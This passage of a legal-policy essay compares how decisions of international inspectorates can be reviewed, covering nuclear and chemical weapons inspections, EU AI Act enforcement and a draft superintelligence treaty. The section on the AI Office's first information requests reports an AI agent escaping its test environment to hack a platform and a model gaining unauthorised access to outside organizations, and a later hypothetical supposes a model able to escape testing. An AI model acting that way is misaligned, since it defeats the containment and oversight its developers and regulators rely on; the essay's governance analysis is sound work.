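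The argument about evidence is weak, because paragraph 19 requires no proof of diversion and the finding of non-compliance concerned cooperation. The argument about impossibility is stronger, although it cannot excuse Iran's conduct before June 2025. It raises a real legal question about whether a war suspends the duty to admit inspectors. Under the standard text, the state and the agency must make special arrangements when unusual circumstances limit access, but there is no provision for what happens if they cannot agree. Iran had to put the question to the Board, where the United States, which had bombed the sites and was sponsoring the resolution, had a vote.

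A December 2025 interview in Iran Daily raised the possibility of taking safeguards disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Arbitrators might rule on inspectors' access in wartime, but they could not overturn the paragraph 19 finding. The Court hears cases only between states, so Iran could not sue the IAEA there.

The report to the Security Council imposes no sanctions by itself, and Russia and China could veto new ones, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Both countries had voted against the resolution. As of mid-November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

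### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, one member state can accuse another and have inspectors sent to check, which is called a challenge inspection. States should first try to settle their doubts by asking questions, which the other state must answer within ten days, but this does not limit their right to demand an inspection. The request can cover any place under the other state's control, declared or not.

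The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the border. The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, 31 of 41, and neither state may vote. Eleven governments can let an inspection go ahead by abstaining or staying away. Like reverse consensus on the UN sanctions list, the rule sets a default that only a large majority can overturn, in this case that the inspection proceeds.

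The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through what is known as managed access. At a military laboratory, for example, it might cover equipment, switch off computer screens or let the inspectors choose a sample of rooms rather than see them all. If the state offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. Nobody rules on disagreements on the spot, but the inspectors describe in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so a state that hides too much risks a damaging report.

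Afterwards the Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to make the request. Both states can take part. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some or all of the costs. This gives a wrongly accused state a form of redress that Iran lacks against the IAEA. But the Council is made up of governments, and the risk of having to pay is unlikely to deter a rich country from making an abusive request.

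No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The 12-hour limit, managed access and the abuse review are therefore untested in a real dispute. Governments may hold back because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser, or because the accused state could request one in return. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, but its lack of use makes that hard to show.

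### The commission for confidentiality disputes

Inspectors learn secrets even when the state manages their access carefully. The OPCW's Commission for the Settlement of Disputes related to Confidentiality deals with disputes about how OPCW staff or member states handle such information. Its 20 members come from five regional groups, serve in a personal capacity, and include diplomats, technicians and lawyers. The Commission can act in a dispute between two member states, or between a state and the OPCW's staff. Companies cannot bring cases themselves, so a chemical company whose formula leaked would have to persuade its government to do so.

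By May 2016, nineteen years after the creation of the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, nobody had asked it to settle a dispute, according to OPCW (2016). Eight years later, its members were still practising conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which serves as the commission's registry. The OPCW's deputy head told them that they were well equipped to act "if called upon" (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

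The commission may have had no cases because the OPCW keeps secrets well, because states don't discover leaks, or because they prefer to complain privately rather than draw attention to a secret with a formal case. The commission probably still gives some reassurance to governments deciding how much to let inspectors see.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani of Brazil, the OPCW's first director-general, brought the organization's best-known legal challenge, against its member states. He took office in 1997, and in May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term that would run until May 2005.

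In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of the council's members and fell well short, with 17 in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

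He took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and many other organizations. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, so the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, "even if it is based on political considerations". It made no difference that the organization's highest body had made the decision.

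The judges found "lack of confidence" in Bustani an extremely vague reason for dismissing him. They reasoned that international officials need independence for the organization's sake as well as their own, and that a fixed term helps protect that independence. If members could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

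The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded him his pay to the end of the term, less anything he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within about two months. The judges did not decide whether the United States had made the threat he alleged.

The judgment protects inspectors less than its language suggests. The members got the change of leadership they had voted for, and the organization paid for it. A government that wants to remove an inconvenient inspector could consider three years' salary a small price. But the ruling came within a year of the complaint, and it makes it harder to claim that such a dismissal is lawful.

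How far the reasoning extends is also uncertain. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, observes that the ruling can be read as taking the review of political bodies in a new direction, but that the head of an organization is more than an employee. The tribunal had jurisdiction because Bustani had an employment contract. A state that objects to a finding of breach would need a court with authority over such disputes, and neither inspectorate has one.

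### The case for keeping findings of breach out of court

Defenders of the present rules can argue that judicial review would be too slow, expose intelligence sources and let judges make political decisions.

Speed matters most when inspectors want to enter a site, because a state with a week's warning can move equipment or clean a laboratory. Findings of breach usually take much longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) records that the IAEA began investigating Iran's earlier secret activities in 2002 and that the Board first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council the following February. When the Board made its second finding, the problems had been outstanding for more than six years, and it then waited almost fifteen months to report it. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*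 (2026), the sponsors of the final resolution listed the repeated delays and said they were meant to give Iran time to change course.

A tribunal that took a year could have finished before the report went to New York. But the Board chose to wait, and another case might require action within days. Paragraph 18 of the safeguards agreement already lets the Board demand urgent action while a dispute continues. The need for speed justifies keeping the Board's decision in force during a challenge, but not ruling out the challenge.

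The argument about intelligence depends on the evidence in each case. North Korea's 1993 referral followed inspections that revealed discrepancies in its declarations. The 2025 finding against Iran relied largely on uranium particles, missing material and explanations that the agency did not find technically credible. A tribunal could examine most of this without identifying a spy or telling Iran anything new about its own nuclear program. Evidence from another government's intelligence service would be harder to handle because, as with UN sanctions, the government might not share it even with judges sitting in closed session. That is a good reason to let the agency defend a finding with whatever evidence it can disclose, but not to exempt findings based on its own measurements from review.

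Deciding whether to report a state unavoidably involves political judgment. The IAEA's founding statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but doesn't define non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew note that the Board reported Romania only for information, after a new government asked inspectors to investigate its predecessor's conduct. The Board did not report some other states that broke their agreements, apparently because they resolved the problem quickly, cooperated well or caused little concern. Governments are better placed than judges to decide whether a report would help or hinder negotiations.

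A tribunal for safeguards could review questions of fact, such as whether inspectors found uranium at a particular site, and questions of procedure, such as whether the Board gave a state every reasonable opportunity to respond, while leaving the Board to decide whether and when to report. The Seabed Disputes Chamber made a similar distinction in 2026, when it left the Seabed Authority's discretion alone but ordered the Authority to respect due process. The distinction would sometimes be hard to make, because the judgment that an agency "is not able to verify" something is partly technical.

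Fisher and Mayhew raise a more practical concern about existing arbitration. If the IAEA lost a case, its credibility could suffer, and the state's win might encourage others to bring weak claims. The risk is smallest when a state has shut inspectors out, since it would struggle to persuade a tribunal that the agency could verify anything. In September 2026 China, Russia and Iran declared that the decision to report Iran "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An independent ruling for the IAEA would have made that claim harder to sustain. The agency would have faced a greater risk on whether the bombing excused Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, which was the question Iran most needed someone other than the Board to answer.

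## Review of AI enforcement in EU law and in draft treaties

AI does not yet have a worldwide inspectorate like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, and no international body can sanction AI developers worldwide. The closest working system is in the European Union, where the European Commission has had enforcement powers over AI companies since August 2026 and judges can review how it uses them. A draft treaty from an American research institute would give the United States and China far greater powers than the Commission has, with no outside review.

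### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The United States did not sign. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

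The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. According to Magliveras (2026), its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, helping members build their own capacity, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. None of these functions would let it inspect a developer or impose a penalty.

Magliveras describes only two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat, and mentions no tribunal or procedure for disputes. The agreement may still have a clause on disputes between members about its meaning, as many founding treaties do, but such a clause would not normally help a company.

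WAICO could need a reviewer later. Magliveras thinks it might issue binding principles without a new treaty. If the Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. WAICO can also accept money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund an organization that writes rules for its industry.

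### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU is a treaty-based organization, and its AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put their models on the EU market. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Its AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

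The Commission can first ask a company for documents and information. It can then evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts. If it finds a problem, it can require the company to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one faces a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

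A procedural regulation sets out how evaluations and fines work. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have. This can include the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission must specify in advance what access it wants, by what technical means and by when.

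It can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and train the model to pass. But the company then has no record of its own if it wants to dispute the result, so a court would depend heavily on the evaluators' notes.

The company can object to an outside expert, for example because the expert has recently worked for a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. Few companies could prove that without access to the expert's contracts.

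### The company's right to be heard

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The company can see the Commission's file only after receiving these findings.

The regulation handles confidential evidence by giving a company's outside advisers more access than the company. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's trade secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see nearly the whole file unredacted if they promise not to share it, even with their client. For example, a competitor might tell the Commission how it prevents a certain kind of cyberattack, and the Commission might use this to argue that the company's safeguards are inadequate. The company's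 outside expert could check the comparison without revealing the competitor's methods to the company.

This gives the company a better chance to answer secret evidence than a person on the UN sanctions list has. But in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers. Its internal papers and those of the scientific panel that advises it also stay closed.

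The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The procedural regulation provides no hearing before such an order. The AI Act incorporates some protection from the EU's product safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment on a restriction, but in urgent cases those rules let the authority act first and hear the company afterwards.

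### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges' powers depend on whether the company is contesting a fine or another kind of order.

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of what the company deserves. If the Commission fined a company €90 million for a three-year breach, and the judges found that it had lasted only one year, they could reduce the fine to €30 million themselves.

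When the Commission orders a company to restrict or withdraw a model, the courts have only their ordinary power to review legality. They can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one, such as an order that lets the company keep selling the model to hospitals but not to the public. The Commission would have to take a new decision.

Judges reviewing legality still examine the evidence. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute over a company merger, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex assessments. But it said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. If the Commission withdrew a model because the model had helped testers plan a cyberattack, judges following this approach could ask whether the test was sound and whether the results showed a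 serious risk. They would probably not choose between two reasonable interpretations of the same results. In the Kadi judgments, the judges also required a solid factual basis, but they checked individual allegations about past events, which is easier than checking a prediction about what a model might do.

Courts therefore review fines most closely, although losing the European market for its main model could cost a developer far more. This difference makes some sense, since judges can recalculate a fine more easily than they can design safety conditions for an AI model. But it makes the timing of a case very important, because the court cannot itself give the company a better order.

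A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision. The company must ask the court's president for a suspension and show that its case is plausible, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Because money can make up for lost revenue later, such a loss usually does not count as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

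Microsoft failed this test in December 2004, when the court's president refused to suspend a Commission order to share technical information with competitors. The court did not rule on the case until September 2007, when it upheld most of the Commission's decision. The General Court can be faster. In 2024 it rejected a challenge by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to its designation under the EU's digital markets law, eight months after the company filed it.

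Even in eight months, newer AI models may overtake the one at issue, before the company wins its case. A large developer would struggle to prove irreparable harm, while a small company with a single product would have a better chance. Fines cause less difficulty, because a company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while its case is pending. If a court suspends payment, the Commission's five-year limit for collecting the fine stops running, so delay does not help the company avoid paying.

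### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

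In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke at a summit in Dublin about the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

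In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had not announced any such order or any fine, and no company was publicly known to have challenged the new powers in court.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents. A company could argue, for instance, that the Act regulates models on the EU market but not an agent still in testing. The EU courts would not defer to the Commission on this, because it is a question of law.

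It is unclear when a company could ask the EU courts to review an AI Office request for information. Mätzler notes that the AI Office called its first letters "simple" requests. In EU competition law, companies generally cannot sue over a simple request, because they are free to ignore it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that under the AI Act, a company that fails to answer can be fined. This gives the company a better argument for immediate review. If the courts rejected that argument, the company would have to either hand over the information or refuse and risk a fine to get a ruling.

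### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, believes that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building such AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs, which create or improve AI models through vast numbers of calculations. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized runs in advance.

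Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, and a technical body to do the daily work. The Council can act only by consensus. It appoints the technical body's director-general and can recall them at any time. Council members pay the regular budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

Any member state can ask for a challenge inspection under Article X, but both Council members, the United States and China, must approve it. The accused state then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and may have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the chemical weapons rules, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, but reversed that default. The United States and China could therefore each block any challenge inspection on their own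 territory, while a third country could not, even if the request was abusive.

Disputes follow a similar path under Article XI. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

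Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to act against anyone who is developing superintelligence or is about to. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of AI chips and military strikes on data centres. The Council reviews each action afterwards to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

Suppose the United States destroys a data centre in another member state because it believes the state is secretly training a prohibited model, and the state says the computers were used for weather forecasting. The state can complain to the Council, but a finding against the United States would presumably need American consent, because the draft does not exclude Council members from their own cases. Even the aviation Council and the chemical weapons council bar states from voting on such cases.

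Only member states can complain, although protective actions may also target countries outside the treaty. The company that owned the computers would have to persuade its government to complain on its behalf, as would a developer whose training run the inspectors had refused. Nobody outside the Council reviews its decisions. The commentary on Article XI mentions that the chemical weapons treaty encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft article does not provide for this.

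### The authors' reasons for leaving decisions to the Council

Scher and colleagues designed the dispute procedure to be fast. Their draft allows five days for answering questions, half the limit in the chemical weapons treaty, because AI develops so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. They hope a fast procedure will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they attack.

This is a sensible aim, but the deadlines apply only to the accused state. The Council has no time limit for its ruling, so two governments that disagreed could leave a complaint undecided indefinitely. Speed is also a weak reason to prevent judges from reviewing protective actions. The Council reviews those actions after they have begun, and an independent panel could do the same without causing delay.

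The authors also argue on political grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that both will have an outsized influence on it, and that a small Council can adapt the rules quickly. They are probably right that neither government would let a tribunal overrule it on a matter it considered vital to its survival. That is a better reason for the two vetoes than for denying other countries independent review of decisions against them. The authors describe the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate the details, so a later version could add independent review.

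*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, calls for an International AI Tribunal to settle disputes under an AI treaty.

### The EU courts and the draft treaty on the six features

| Feature | EU courts and the AI Act | Executive Council in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | A company that receives a binding decision from the Commission | Member states only |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | The Commission's evidence and the company's | Inspection reports, the technical body's records, and whatever states and their intelligence services share |
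| How closely it looks | Decides the amount of a fine afresh; checks the legality and factual basis of other orders | No stated standard for violations; necessity, proportionality and targeting for protective actions |
| What its finding does | Annuls an order, or cancels, reduces or increases a fine | Can lead to more monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or protective actions |
| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | No AI Act case yet; eight months to over three years in the ByteDance and Microsoft cases; no automatic suspension | Five days for the accused state's explanation, but no deadline for a ruling; no suspensive effect |
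| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | EU governments appoint the judges; the EU budget pays | The governments on the Council are the reviewers, and they fund the coalition |

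## Which review model suits which decision of an AI agency

No existing review model would suit every decision of an AI agency. A year-long procedure may be tolerable for someone with a frozen bank account who can still draw money for food and rent, but it is useless for challenging an inspection that ends the next day.

| Model | Who may complain | What evidence the reviewer sees | How closely it looks | What its finding does | How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | Who appoints and pays |
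|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside court (EU courts, Kadi) | People and entities named in an EU measure | What the EU authority produces, including closed evidence | Procedure and facts in full | Annuls the EU measure, but not the UN listing | Over 11 years for Kadi; the measure continues | EU governments appoint; the EU pays |
| Ombudsperson with reverse consensus (UN sanctions) | People and entities on one list | What states volunteer, and the petitioner's account | Afresh, on present facts | Delists unless all 15 states object or one refers the case to the Security Council | 12½ to 14 months; the measure continues | The Secretary-General appoints; the UN pays |
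| Compliance panel (World Bank Inspection Panel) | Two or more affected people | All the Bank's project records | Whether the Bank broke its own policies and caused harm | Leads management to propose an action plan | About 13 months if on time; the project continues | The Board appoints; the Bank pays |
| Ombudsman (European Ombudsman) | EU citizens and residents | The institution's files, including classified ones | Law, internal rules and good administration | Recommends | Five months on average; the measure continues | The European Parliament elects; the EU pays |
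| Fresh appeal (World Bank Sanctions Board) | Companies and individuals facing a sanction | The investigators' case and the company's reply | Facts and penalty afresh | Sets the final sanction | Often two years or more with the investigation; suspension from contracts usually continues | The Bank's directors appoint; the Bank pays |
| Legality court (Seabed Disputes Chamber) | Contractors, would-be contractors and member states | Both sides' documents and arguments | Legality and due process, but not discretion | Binds the Authority | 43 days to an interim order; penalties wait, except in emergencies | The Tribunal's judges choose; mainly member states pay |

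Only the Seabed Disputes Chamber's rules normally delay a penalty while a case is pending. The European Ombudsman reaches a final result fastest, but its decisions are not binding. For its most urgent decisions, an AI agency would need faster review than any of these bodies provides.

The four cases below are hypothetical. They assume an agency that can inspect data centres and halt training runs, under a council of states that can ban chip sales.

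### A hypothetical inspection of a data centre

Suppose one country tells the agency that a data centre in another country holds 20,000 undeclared AI chips and is training a prohibited model. The agency wants inspectors there the next day. If the tip is wrong, the operator loses working time and may expose its methods and its customers' data. The host country may also suspect that the inspection is a cover for spying.

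A review before the inspection would have to finish within hours, because an operator with a week's warning could destroy the evidence. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the host country 24 hours to admit inspectors, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A panel could examine the tip in the same 24 hours without delaying the inspection. The searches would not stop the operator from deleting files, but the operator would have the same opportunity without a panel.

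The panel would need to see the intelligence and learn enough about its origin to judge whether it is credible. It could compare the intelligence with satellite images or the site's electricity use. It should not have to decide whether the operator broke the treaty, since the inspectors will determine that.

An AI agency could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead by default, but give three independent people on call the power to stop it.

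The weakness of this model is that the panel would hear only the agency and the accusing country, so it would probably approve almost every request. A second hearing after the inspection, with the operator present, would correct some of this. The panel could also make a country pay for an abusive request, and could trust a country's next tip less if, for example, nine of its last ten had led to nothing.

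### A hypothetical order to halt a training run

Suppose the agency's monitors find that a half-trained model can escape from its test environment, and the agency orders the developer to stop training. The developer's chips sit idle, and it may lose customers to competitors. If a reviewer lifts a justified order, the public bears the risk.

The MIRI draft would let the technical body pause a run, or a class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. The director-general's emergency changes to the limits on training lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. A pause could have a similar time limit.

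When the agency issues an order against one developer, the reviewer should decide the case afresh on the facts, as the World Bank's Sanctions Board does. A court that reviewed only legality would offer the developer little protection, because almost any order could satisfy a test as loose as "worrisome". Legality review is better suited to an order against a whole class of training runs, because such an order is closer to a general safety rule. In both cases the reviewer needs the monitors' test results, the training records and a saved copy of the model to repeat the tests on.

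A developer challenging an agency's order needs an answer within days, but the technical questions may take much longer to resolve. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation. They understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, although they had full access to their own systems. Outside reviewers could hardly count on being faster. The reviewer must therefore decide whether the order stays in force before it knows whether the order is right.

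### When a halt order should stay in force

That decision depends on comparing two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the order is right, *R* the daily harm if the reviewer suspends a justified order, and *C* the daily harm if the agency enforces a mistaken one.

If the review takes *T* days, suspending the order has an expected cost of *pRT*, because suspension does harm only if the order was right. Keeping it in force has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*CT*. The number of days cancels out, so the order should stay in force when

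*pR* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*R* + *C*).

Suppose that enforcing a mistaken halt order costs $2 million a day, suspending a justified one does $10 million of harm a day, and the order has a 30 per cent chance of being justified. Suspending it during review then has an expected cost of $3 million a day, while enforcing it has an expected cost of $1.4 million, so the order stays in force even though it is probably wrong. Over a 60-day review, the difference is $96 million. Enforcement has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the order is justified exceeds 2/12, or about 17 per cent.

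The rule adapts a formula from *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, in which Posner (1986) compared the same two mistakes to decide whether a manufacturer had to keep supplying a distributor with surgical staplers until the trial. He counted only irreparable harm, which a later award of money would not make good. If an AI agency had to repay $1.5 million of the developer's daily loss after a mistaken halt, *C* would fall to $0.5 million and the break-even point to about 5 per cent. A compensation fund would therefore justify keeping orders in force on weaker evidence.

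The stapler case also showed the limits of compensation. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses, but the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months after the order. Judge Swygert, dissenting from Posner's ruling, thought the order might have helped destroy a company whose value no bond could measure. An AI developer with one product would run the same risk.

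The harm may also change during a training run. If *R* is $1 million a day in the first month, suspending the order has an expected cost of $0.3 million a day, compared with $1.4 million for enforcing it, so the reviewer should suspend it. If *R* reaches $10 million a day near the end of the run, the reviewer should enforce it. The sensible ruling would let training continue only up to a fixed point.

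### When the agency estimates the risk itself

In practice *p* and *R* would probably come from the agency, which has already decided that its order is right. Suppose the 30 per cent and the $10 million above are the agency's own figures, and an independent panel suspects that it has overstated one or both by a factor of two:

| Whose figures | *p* | *R* per day | *pR* | (1 − *p*)*C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
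| The agency's | 30% | $10 million | $3.0 million | $1.4 million | Stays in force |
| Panel halves *R* | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1.4 million | Stays in force, narrowly |
| Panel halves *p* | 15% | $10 million | $1.5 million | $1.7 million | Suspended, narrowly |
| Panel halves both | 15% | $5 million | $0.75 million | $1.7 million | Suspended |

The situation in the last row is quite likely, because one faulty test could make the model look both more dangerous and more likely to break the rules. *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (Lichtman, 2002) makes a related criticism of the usual approach. Courts weigh the harms because they may be wrong about who will win, but they are generally just as uncertain about the harms.

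An agency that chooses *R* can also win every time. An order with only a 1 per cent chance of being right stays in force as long as the agency puts the harm above $198 million a day. Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, a harm with no sensible upper limit in dollars, so on their view the rule would keep practically every halt order in force. That result may be correct for some models, but it would make the review a formality.

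The panel can limit this by insisting that *R* measure only the extra harm from letting this particular run continue for one more day, not the total danger of advanced AI. The agency should have to explain how the run could cause that harm before the review ends, and the panel should make its own estimate. The panel could also use the agency's record to adjust *p*. If panels had upheld only half as many orders as the agency predicted, halving *p* would be a reasonable start.

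Developers have the opposite bias. Brooks and Schwartz argue in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* that when rights are uncertain, parties count the full benefit of their actions but discount the harm to others. A developer would therefore be too willing to continue training. It can also document *C* with invoices, while *R* remains a forecast. A panel should be careful not to give *C* more weight just because it is better documented.

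Some lawyers reject such formulas. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called the attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner acknowledged that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors, and offered the formula as an aid to analysis, not a new legal standard. It is best used the same way here. A panel may be unable to say whether *p* is 25 or 35 per cent, but it can often say whether *p* is clearly above the 17 per cent break-even point.

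A treaty should explicitly require judges to weigh the harms, because they may otherwise decline to do so. In 2022 the US Supreme Court suspended a federal rule on vaccination and testing at large employers. The government expected the rule to save over 6,500 lives, but the Court said it was not its role to weigh such trade-offs. *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (Brooks, 2023) called this conclusion startling.

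### A hypothetical ban on chip sales

Suppose the council bans sales of AI chips to a named company because it believes the company passed chips to a secret project. The ban harms the company, its staff and customers, and the firms that supply it. The agency can reasonably act before hearing the company's case, since the company might otherwise stockpile chips. But the hearing should follow within weeks and a final ruling within months, because a company that wins after two years may have fallen too far behind to recover.

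The reviewer needs sales records, ownership documents and evidence of where the chips went. Much of this could come from the agency's own files. The MIRI draft requires member states to register larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, to update the register at least every 90 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The agency could show the company most of these records without exposing an intelligence source.

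This is the easiest of the four decisions to review well because it depends mainly on past events. A fresh appeal fits best, but the agency should bear the burden of proof, as the EU authority did in the 2013 Kadi judgment. Under the Sanctions Board's rule, the company might have to prove that chips it no longer owned had never reached the secret project. A yearly review could then assess whether the measure is still justified, as the UN Ombudsperson's reviews do.

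The model fails if the only evidence of the secret project comes from a government that will not share it. It also cannot guarantee that a company that wins its challenge gets any chips, because a country that makes them could refuse to export them even after the agency lifts its ban.

### A hypothetical leak of trade secrets

If inspectors copy part of a developer's training code during a lawful visit and a competitor later obtains it, the developer loses an advantage that no ruling can restore. If the inspectors also leaked the model's weights, criminals could run the model without its safeguards.

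A reviewer must act within hours to prevent further disclosure of a trade secret, but can take a year to decide a claim for compensation. Bray explains in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026) that if a court waits until after the trial to forbid the disclosure, it may be too late. Review would therefore be most useful before a leak, when a panel could rule on what inspectors may copy and where they must keep the copies.

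To prove a leak, the developer needs the agency's access records, the inspectors' devices and the competitor's copy. It also has to rule out its own employees and outside hackers as the source. A leak would be very hard to prove if the agency could make the developer switch off its logging, as the European Commission can. The agency could instead have a third party keep a sealed log that only the reviewer may open.

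Most of the bodies in the table review decisions, so they are poorly suited to claims over leaks. A developer harmed by a leak needs a tribunal that can award damages, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber can, and the agency must waive its immunity for such claims. An ombudsman could separately investigate whether the agency's security was adequate. Scher and colleagues note that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency face criminal penalties for leaks, but these penalties do not compensate the victim. Their draft treaty makes it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity, while for an inspected state's secrets it tells inspectors to take "absolute care".

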